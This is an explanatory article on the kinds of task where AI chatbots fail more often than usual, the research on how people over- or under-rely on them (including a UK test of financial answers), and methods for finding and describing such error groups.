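# AI Tools and Their Unseen Failures: How to Find a Model's Blind Spots and Tell Users About Them

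## What a blind spot is and why it matters that users do not see it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject in the same fluent prose, but their accuracy varies far more than their prose. A model may answer most pension questions correctly and still fail on most of those where two tax rules interact. Those questions are a blind spot, meaning a describable kind of task on which a model fails much more often than it does overall. The task has to be describable because users can only watch for a weakness that somebody can put into words.

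The British consumer organisation Which? found a likely blind spot when it asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The actual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the planted mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. One question isn't enough to establish a failure rate, but the result is a reason to test more questions that rest on a false premise.

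The error boundary separates the inputs a model handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function *f*, which takes an input *x* and the model's output *h(x)* and returns "true" if that output is correct and "false" if it is not. In the paper's example, a hospital model that predicts readmissions is wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and right for everyone else. The doctor who uses it has a mental function of her own, *m*, which takes what she can see of a patient and returns "trust" or "don't trust". She isn't told *f*, so she builds *m* from a limited number of cases, and she may not see the same features of the patient as the model does.

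Where *m* and *f* disagree, she can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is acting on a wrong output, as when she sends home a young patient whom the model has misjudged. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, as when she overrides an accurate prediction for an older patient because the model once failed on a younger one. Both terms describe outcomes and imply no blame. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, repeats the example of a person who is right 60% of the time using an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, where following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

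Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. A pharmacist who approves every dose the software suggests without opening the patient's record shows this bias, even if every dose is correct. The EU's AI Act already calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to it, in a passage Kim quotes in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

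### Calibration and discrimination

An obvious remedy would be for the tool to attach a confidence figure to each answer. Such a figure can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so seven in ten of the answers marked 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well the figure separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect.

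Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and three invented signals.

| Signal | Confidence on the seven right answers | Confidence on the three wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all | 70% on all | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 100% on five, 40% on two | 40% on all | Yes | 0.86 |
| C | 99% on all | 95% on all | No | 1.0 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users find the three errors. With signal B, a user who rechecks the five answers marked 40% will find every error and recheck two correct answers unnecessarily. Signal C is badly overconfident, since every answer it marks 95% is wrong, but a user who has learned the right cutoff can use it to separate all the errors from the correct answers.

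A published accuracy figure works like signal A, and so does the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Both may be true, but neither gives the user a reason to check one answer before another.

### Ignorance as a hazard of its own

A wrong answer does no damage by itself. Copilot's ISA advice hurts nobody until a saver pays in the extra £5,000 and no bank, adviser or spouse stops the payment in time. As a rough formula:

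harm rate = P(output is wrong) × P(user acts, given that it is wrong) × P(no later check catches it, given both)

Engineers who improve the model lower the first factor, its error rate. What users know about the tool affects the other two, which can rise as the first falls. If a tool errs 10% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, uncaught errors remain in 5% of cases. If a new version errs 5% of the time but its users stop checking, the figure is still 5%, and the improvement has only saved users the effort of checking.

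Knowing where a tool fails can matter more than a large gain in accuracy. Suppose two tools each answer 1,000 tax questions and each get 100 wrong. For both, 80 of the errors fall among 160 questions that combine several tax rules, so each tool is wrong half the time on those questions and only about 2% of the time on the rest. Each tool's users have time to check 160 answers, and a check always exposes an error. The first tool's users know that it is weak on questions that combine rules, so they check only those. They catch 80 errors and act on the other 20. The second tool's users know only that it is 90% accurate, so they spread their checks evenly. They catch about 16 errors and act on the other 84, about four times as many as the first group.

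The example works because the errors cluster. If they had been spread randomly across the 1,000 questions, there would have been no pattern to know about, and both groups would have acted on about 84 errors.

Bansal and colleagues tested something close to this with paid online workers, who watched objects pass on a simulated assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin gave a verdict on whether it was defective, and the worker either accepted the verdict or pressed a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The defects followed a random rule that workers could not learn, so they could score well only by working out when Marvin was wrong.

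Most workers improved with practice, though they could misread the pattern at first. One worker, whose Marvin failed on every small circle, first learned to distrust only the small red ones. She kept losing money on small blue ones before she realised that colour didn't matter. Workers scored higher when one short rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two, and scores generally fell as objects had more features. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fit the description and 15% of the rest, workers barely improved, and the share choosing correctly stayed near half.

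Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with exactly the same accuracy can produce different results when people work with them. The evidence is narrow. It comes from a toy task with 25 workers per condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning look better than it was. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes comparisons between patterns of AI error as rare, which suggests that few similar studies have followed.

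### A test on money questions

In July 2026 Saturn, a British firm that builds AI software for financial advisers, commissioned a test of the models that consumers use for money questions. It published the results in September as *Artificial Authority* (2026). According to Rachana Baid in Mint, an experienced paraplanner (the person who prepares the research behind an adviser's recommendations) put 121 questions to 18 models. Because answers vary between attempts, each model answered each question five times, for a total of 10,890 responses. Topics included pensions, mortgages, student loans, debt and inheritance tax.

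An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would think essential.

By that standard, the 17 current models passed 43% of the time, excluding one retired model. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that they passed 54% of the time on general questions that needed no calculation, and 12% of the time on multi-part questions with interacting tax rules and precise figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, came last, failing 82% of all questions, and Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* puts its failure rate on hard questions at 99%.

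The hard questions fit the definition of a blind spot well, since anyone can recognise a question with several interacting tax rules before asking it. But some of the drop comes from the all-or-nothing marking, which makes questions with more required items fail more often whatever the model's weaknesses are. A model that gets each required item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass 81% of questions with two required items, 59% of those with five and 35% of those with ten.

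The types of error also show that "wrong 57% of the time", as most headlines put it, is a loose description of what the paraplanner found. By Randall's figures, 55.5% of the failures were incomplete answers or answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, which would be about 3.5% of all answers if each failure had a single cause. A points system would have made the results look less severe. When Which? put 15 money questions to five free tools, its researchers gave each answer up to 20 marks on each of five criteria, so an answer that left out a deadline lost only some of its marks.

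Omissions can still harm users. One model advised a person in debt to pay off the highest interest rates first but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Actuarial Post reports outright errors, including a pension tax mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have exposed a saver to a £17,500 charge, and an invented rule that a graduate moving abroad could stop repaying a student loan. According to Mint, the models rarely flagged uncertainty, and their wrong answers sounded just like the right ones.

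Saturn stands to gain from these results because it sells specialised software to human advisers, and evidence that general chatbots are unreliable helps its case. More than 750 advice firms use its products, and Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that Saturn planned to launch a new AI system for such firms in September, the month the results came out. The numbers may still be accurate, but Saturn and its paraplanner chose the questions and the list of essentials, and the pass rate depends heavily on both. The press accounts all rely on Saturn's own report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 43% figure would also be more informative alongside the score of a human adviser, or of an ordinary person with a search engine, under the same rules. The ranking of question types is probably more reliable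 than the headline figure.

A test of this kind measures only wrong outputs, not whether people would act on them. A survey of 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who invest or might do so provides some evidence on that. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, ran the survey on 24 July 2026 and reported it in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Of the respondents, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check the sources it cites, yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. At least 24% must therefore have understood the need to check sources and still thought it fine to rely on AI output alone. These are stated attitudes and may not match behaviour, but they suggest that people can know in general that a tool is fallible and draw no practical conclusion from it, perhaps because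 they still don't know which answers to doubt. They have to guess from the answers they have already seen, a habit that researchers model as a "human generalization function".

### The cost of too much warning

Warning people off everything would reduce overreliance, but it would also make them reject correct answers. The payoffs in the Marvin game illustrate the tradeoff. If accepting a right answer gains *g*, accepting a wrong one loses *c*, and refusing the tool gains nothing, then accepting makes money on average only when the chance *p* that the answer is right exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). With a loss of 16 cents and a gain of 4, that threshold is 80%. Suppose Marvin is right 90% of the time on some kind of object, but an exaggerated warning convinces workers that the figure is 70%. They will refuse every verdict on those objects, and each refusal will cost them 2 cents on average.

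People sometimes reject machine advice they know is informative. Dorsch and Moll (2024) discuss this tendency, usually called algorithm aversion, in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*. How much overstated warnings contribute to it is less certain than the arithmetic.

How much a refusal harms someone depends on what they would do instead. In *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, King's College London researchers calculated that even the most cautious AI set-up would leave an investor with more money than a human adviser who charges more than 1.03% a year. But the comparison charged no fee for the AI, and the researchers also found that most of the tools gave up long-term growth for little extra protection. The law firm Hassans argues in *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) that the people most likely to rely on chatbots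 for money questions could never have afforded an adviser, and that regulating every general-purpose model as an adviser would probably lead the tools to refuse such questions.

The wording of a warning matters a great deal in the example of the tool with 1,000 tax questions. If a notice scares users away from all tax questions, they avoid 100 errors but lose 900 correct answers. If it warns them only about questions that combine several tax rules, they avoid 80 errors and lose only 80 correct answers, even if they discard every answer to those questions without checking it.

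## Why people misjudge where an AI tool fails

People can misjudge an AI tool before they use it, by expecting it to do well at a task where it usually fails. They can also misjudge it afterwards, by accepting a wrong answer they could have caught. Suppose a chatbot correctly explained a simple pension rule to a saver last week. She makes the first mistake if she now relies on it for a question that combines three tax rules, and the second if the reply leaves out a deadline and she acts on it anyway. Knowing the tool's weak spots would help her choose tasks, but to catch the missing deadline she also has to read the reply carefully, and people often don't.

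### Expecting success on the wrong tasks

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions, whereas users decide for themselves what to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, express the difference as two sums:

performance on a fixed test = Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a question, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the upper sum, *p(x)* is question *x*'s share of the test, which is the same for every model. In the lower sum, *h(x | f)* is question *x*'s share of the questions people ask model *f*. People ask different models different things, depending on what they think each can do. A model's performance in use therefore depends both on how much it gets right and on how well people predict what it will get right.

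Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model 2 answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but it fails on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn earlier. Model 2 scores at least as well as Model 1 on any fixed test. Someone who tries Model 1 soon sees that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. Someone who sees Model 2 solve a multivariable problem assumes that it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all three kinds of question.

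Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Model 1's user gets 100 answers, all correct. Model 2's user gets 300 answers, of which 100 are wrong, so her model is right only 67% of the time. Vafa and colleagues count this as worse performance, although she also gets 100 more correct answers than Model 1's user. Which user is better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two users are equally well off. In the Marvin game, a right answer earned 4 cents and a wrong one cost 16, so Model 1's user would make $4 and Model 2's user would lose $8.

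The paper also proves that when a stronger model answers correctly everything that a weaker one does, and neither is perfect or useless, there is always some pattern of use in which the weaker model does better. But the proof requires only one such pattern, and it can be unrealistic, such as users bringing the stronger model only questions it fails. Whether real users behave anything like this is an empirical question.

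The researchers surveyed people online to measure what they call the human generalization function, *b(x | x′, f)*, which is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after she has seen its answer to a different question, *x′*. For each of 15 pairs of questions, each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise her estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from academic subjects and law to reasoning puzzles.

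Most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's mind. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from a correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to spot pairs that would shift beliefs, and showed people more of those. BERT predicted these pairs with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right. This suggests people's inferences are regular enough that a designer has some chance of anticipating the false expectations a good answer will create. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise her belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

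These inferences make sense for people, since a person who can do a hard problem can usually do a similar easy one. They worked less well for Meta's 2023 model Llama-2 70B. It correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but failed a line of basic arithmetic. It also solved a puzzle about which footballer ended up in which position, then got an almost identical one wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

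Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. They gave wrong answers more weight as the stakes rose, to represent users who want more certainty before they rely on a model. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who wants 99% certainty, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

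The reversal is a weak result. The gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and could well be chance. At the 99% threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong, and getting fewer questions wrong does not improve it. Read this way, the scores imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed and gave Alpaca about 61%. It is safer to conclude that people foresaw the failures of all eight models about equally badly, and that a more capable model was no easier to predict. The models are also old, and people may have learned a good deal about chatbots since 2024.

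Newer models can still get the hard part of a task right and fail at an easy part. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with draggable pieces, but couldn't reliably finish the task from a single prompt, most often because the chess positions were impossible. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable, but would at least check that the page worked. Mineault and colleagues argue that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong. The chess test is informal, and they admit that later models may pass it.

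### Expecting one general ability

People's expectations might improve if they saw a tool's results on many questions instead of one. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers had matched the AI teammates to the human ones topic by topic, so any difference in how participants judged them had to come from their ideas about AI.

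The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as the result of a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to both the real scores and the scores participants expected. This let them infer how able participants thought a teammate was in each topic, and how closely they thought ability in one topic was related to ability in another.

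Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and expected another person to beat it by 0.8. Feedback removed much of this difference within the first four to six sets. But after all 16 sets, participants still rated the stronger AI teammates about 0.6 points higher than people who had done equally well.

Participants learned less about where the AI was strong and weak. They did form separate views of each topic, but they expected an AI's abilities to be much more correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. With the weaker AI teammates, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round. Their estimates for video games and mathematics were already too low, so the feedback made those estimates less accurate. In the last round, their estimates for each topic were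 still too close to the AI's overall average.

A user who thinks this way will miss blind spots even when she knows roughly how accurate the tool is overall. She will trust it too much on its worst topic and too little on its best. A single bad result can also put her off using it for things it does well.

In the same experiment, participants who received no feedback and thought they had done badly on a set of questions also lowered their estimate of another person's score. But they gave an AI much the same score however hard they found the questions. People who do this when asking an AI about money could lose some. In Saturn's test, the models failed far more often on questions with several interacting tax rules. Most savers would find those questions hard too, so a user's own confusion would have been a useful warning.

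Kelly and colleagues describe beliefs that move together, which seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't change people's beliefs. The difference may be how much people saw. One answer about a sitcom is poor evidence about mathematics, but a score of 3 out of 12 looks like evidence about the tool as a whole. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and Kelly and colleagues used only trivia questions and models from before ChatGPT became widespread. Users who now spend hours a week with one assistant may have a more detailed picture of it.

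### Accepting a wrong answer

Even a well-chosen question sometimes gets a wrong answer, and the user then has to decide whether to believe it, reject it or admit that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always decline to answer.

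The researchers chose the questions so that the AI advice would be wrong. Details like these rarely appear in online text, and the model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, got them wrong almost every time. Newer models did much better. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on Monica's car but often answered the other questions correctly. The experiments therefore measure what people do when the advice is wrong, not how often a current chatbot would mislead them.

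| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
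| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 1a, people in the AI group could send each question to the live model before answering. They declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% in the group without AI. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with wrong answers the model had already given. The gap between the groups grew slightly.

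Study 2 added payment and a measure of confidence. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Payment did not significantly change how often people said "I don't know", but it improved accuracy both for people who could use the AI and for those who couldn't. People with access to the AI also asked for its advice less often when paid, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. Without payment, people who could use the AI were right about a third as often as those who couldn't, yet they rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, against 29.6. With payment, the ratings were 73.5 and 37.7.

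People without AI declined to answer much less often in Study 2 than in Study 1. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged guessing, and that participants might have forgotten about the money. In Study 3 they dropped the ratings and reminded participants of the payment before every question. With payment, "I don't know" answers became more common both with and without AI, and requests for advice fell from 5.27 questions to 4.53. But paid participants with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

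In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now do in many search engines. This made little difference. People declined to answer 1% of the time without payment, almost the same as when they had to ask for the advice, and 7% of the time with payment. A designer can't assume that people will ignore wrong advice just because they didn't ask for it.

In Study 4, paid participants gained as much for a correct answer as they lost for a wrong one, so answering made money on average only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and about 34% wrongly, and lost around 0.7 cents per question. Those with AI answered 14% correctly and about 79% wrongly, and lost around 6.5 cents per question, so they would have done better to decline every question.

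Some people must also have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for the model's wrong one. People with the AI gave far fewer correct answers than the group without it. If they had used it only when they had no idea of the answer, they would have given just as many. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research on human advisers, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards the advice.

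It is less clear why the option to say "I don't know" becomes less appealing. People may trust the AI, a ready answer may make it feel easier to commit, or fluent wording may reduce the doubt that would have made them pause. A conversational tone may add to the effect. Some online workers may also have copied whatever was on the screen to finish sooner. Low effort probably explains part of the result, since payment reduced reliance on the advice, but a large gap remained even with money at stake. The stakes were only 10 cents a question, and the researchers don't know what effect larger ones would have.

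Film trivia is an unusual task, and wrong details are easier to notice than missing ones. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, with advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In a further experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and those who did became more confident in the AI and in themselves.

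Participants in this research had read a notice that such systems can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. Every participant read it, so its effect is unknown, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. This matters for financial questions because more than half of the failures in Saturn's test were omissions or incomplete answers. A user who checks such an answer for mistakes may find nothing wrong with it.

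### Judging one's own work with AI

People who work with AI may also lose track of how well they are doing themselves. Here they are judging work they produced with the tool, whereas the calibration gap is the mismatch between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, a study led by Aalto University in Finland, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools.

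*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this kind of evidence, reports that participants using AI scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without it. They overestimated their scores by about 4 points, which is more than the tool had helped them. The 3-point gain comes from a comparison with a norm, so it is less certain than if the researchers had randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. The review also reports another experiment with 452 people.

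Without AI, people who score badly on a test tend to overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* explains this by what people can see of their own work. Someone who reasons badly without help usually produces a visibly poor answer, which gives her some warning. With AI, she can hand in something that looks like an expert's work without understanding the problem any better, so she can learn little from how the answer looks about whether it is right.

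According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), a news item on the same research from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, people who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident. Participants expected extra pay for judging their own performance accurately, so a lack of motivation doesn't fully explain the errors. Most rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and they often just pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. A general understanding of how language models work evidently isn't enough to predict which logic problems a model will get wrong.

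People don't always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test by an average of 0.53 to 0.93 points. The group without AI underestimated itself the most, but the differences between groups were not significant. The AUROC of people's confidence in their answers was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group that had AI and no other intervention, and it did not differ significantly across the experiment.

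The results may differ because people were judging different things. In Aalto's research, they rated work they had just done with AI, while in *Designing Against Deskilling* they predicted a test score. Even if that isn't the reason, using AI doesn't necessarily make people overconfident about everything they do.

### Whether trusting a usually reliable tool is a mistake

Much of this behaviour might be sensible. As in Passi and colleagues' example, following a tool that is almost always right can be the best policy even when the tool misleads the user, especially if she has no easy way to check it. An experimenter who gives people bad advice and counts how many follow it may be observing a habit that usually serves them well.

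Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the AI advice in their experiments was almost always wrong, so following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This only partly answers the objection. Participants gained nothing by deferring, but nobody had told them that the model was bad at these questions, and they got no feedback that would have shown them. Someone who believed that chatbots get film trivia right more than half the time was following the payment rule correctly when she answered instead of saying "I don't know". The researchers say they haven't tested whether AI advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

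The effect of payment is better evidence against the idea that participants used the AI because they had judged it reliable. Paid and unpaid participants had the same advice available, yet the paid ones asked for it less and gave more correct answers. The ten-cent payment can't have changed how reliable the AI was, so some unpaid participants were probably deferring to save effort. That can also be reasonable when nothing is at stake, but it becomes a problem if people carry the habit into decisions about their pension or medicine.

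A stronger test mixes good advice with bad. Shaw and Nave (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026) gave people seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others, chosen at random, with the tempting wrong answer, stated confidently. The researchers call the result "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

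In an experiment with 359 people, those without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% somewhat overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot, because the wrong advice matched the mistake many would have made by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

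These numbers support the objection more than the term "surrender" suggests. If the chatbot's advice were wrong half the time, people with access to it would still have gotten about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% without it. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and can be the best choice when the system is better than the user.

The objection doesn't justify how little people distinguished good advice from bad. They could have checked these answers with a bit of thought, but mostly they didn't. Their confidence also rose by 11.7 percentage points, about twice the average gain in accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong advice.

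People are less accurate when they are rushed, with or without AI. In an experiment with 485 people, a 30-second limit per question reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted a chatbot at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% when its advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People in a rush benefit most from a correct tool, but they are also poorly placed to notice when it fails.

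Shaw and Nave's last experiment comes closest to answering the objection, because it let participants learn that the tool was unreliable. Of 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they became more selective without becoming suspicious of everything. But they still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

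Effort also changed how much the tool helped. Among people with no bonus and no feedback, accuracy was 49.6% with the chatbot available and 42.4% without it. Among those with both, it was 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without. The chatbot, which was wrong half of the time, helped only the people who weren't trying very hard. The figures without the chatbot are rough because they rest on one question per person, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. Even people who consulted the chatbot every time saw only about three wrong answers, which is not much to learn from.

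To test whether people trust an AI too much, researchers have to give them a fair chance to learn how reliable it is on each kind of question, either by stating the figures or by providing enough feedback for people to work them out. Researchers also need to compare how often people follow the tool where it is strong and where it is weak, and check both against how well the same people would do alone. The Marvin game met most of these conditions on a toy task, and its workers learned to override the AI when its errors followed a simple rule.

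By the last round of Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, participants had seen results for 36 questions on each topic. Scores from so few questions are noisy, so it is reasonable to keep the estimate for each topic fairly close to the overall average. But participants kept their estimates closer together for an AI than for a person, on nearly identical evidence, so caution about small samples can't fully explain the pattern. They seem to have assumed from the start that an AI has one general level of ability.

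The objection is strongest for a user who knows only a tool's overall record, which may be good enough to justify following the tool on everything. The objection no longer holds once she knows about a blind spot, because she can stop following the tool there and keep following it elsewhere.

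## Finding groups of tasks on which the model fails

To find a model's blind spots, an evaluator usually starts with results she already has, such as the model's answers to 1,000 test questions. She marks each answer right or wrong and sorts the questions into groups, which researchers call slices. She then works out the error rate in each slice, describes each high-error slice in words, and checks whether the model also fails on new questions that fit the description. The automatic search for slices with high error rates is called slice discovery.

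The choice of questions and the way answers are marked both affect which groups of tasks the model appears to fail on. The questions shouldn't come from the model's training data because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, a deep-learning model usually fits that data almost perfectly. All-or-nothing marking like Saturn's exaggerates any weakness on questions with many required items.

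### Coverage and error ratio

A group deserves a warning if it contains a good share of the model's errors and the model fails often within it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measure these two qualities separately. If *D_w* is the set of questions the model got wrong, *D_c* is the set it got right and *G* is the group, then:

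coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

The vertical bars mean the number of questions in a set, and ∩ means the questions that are in both sets. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 30 of those errors fall among 60 questions about pensions held abroad. The group's coverage is 30/100, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1.0. For the whole test, the error ratio is 100/900, or 0.11. A user who stops asking the model about pensions held abroad avoids 30% of its errors and gives up about 3% of its correct answers.

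Either measure can mislead by itself. All 1,000 questions together have a coverage of 1.0, but a warning about all of them would help nobody. A group with one right answer and one wrong answer has the same error ratio as the pension group, yet it accounts for only 1% of the errors. The error ratio also can't be calculated when the model gets every question in a group wrong, because that would mean dividing by zero, even though such a group is the clearest kind of blind spot. Stringham and colleagues left one type of school maths problem out of their analysis because accuracy on it was 0%, which would have distorted the comparison.

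They consider a group worth teaching users about if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means at least one answer in three is wrong. They also say the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that in medical diagnosis one wrong answer in four might be enough. The 80% threshold in the Marvin game corresponds to an error ratio of 0.25.

### Sorting by known labels

The simplest way to group tasks is to use labels that the test already has. Stringham and colleagues did this with the mathematics and health sections of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions labelled by subject. They also used MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 school maths problems, each linked to one of 49 skills in the American curriculum, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

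With a threshold of 0.5, GPT-4o had one weak skill in MathCAMPS, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%. On MMLU's health questions, GPT-3.5-turbo had two weak subjects, which together accounted for 36.7% of its errors. On the mathematics questions, every subject counted as weak, so a list of weak subjects would be no more useful than a warning about mathematics in general.

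These results show that some blind spots can be described, but a warning based on them would leave out most of the errors in three of the four cases. A warning written for one model also can't simply be reused for another. All of the models are now old, so readers can infer little about current models from these particular weak skills.

A label can also be a rule about the text itself. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that look for strings that indicate an error in a model's output. Three filters caught 51.7% of the errors that Qwen-7B made when writing MLIR, a language used inside compilers. One of the three, which only looked for operations that don't exist, caught 35.0% of the errors.

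Labels are less useful when nobody has recorded what makes a task hard. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The paper hypothesizes that details such as a patient's age and sex don't capture the main causes of error, so groups based on them often differ little in accuracy.

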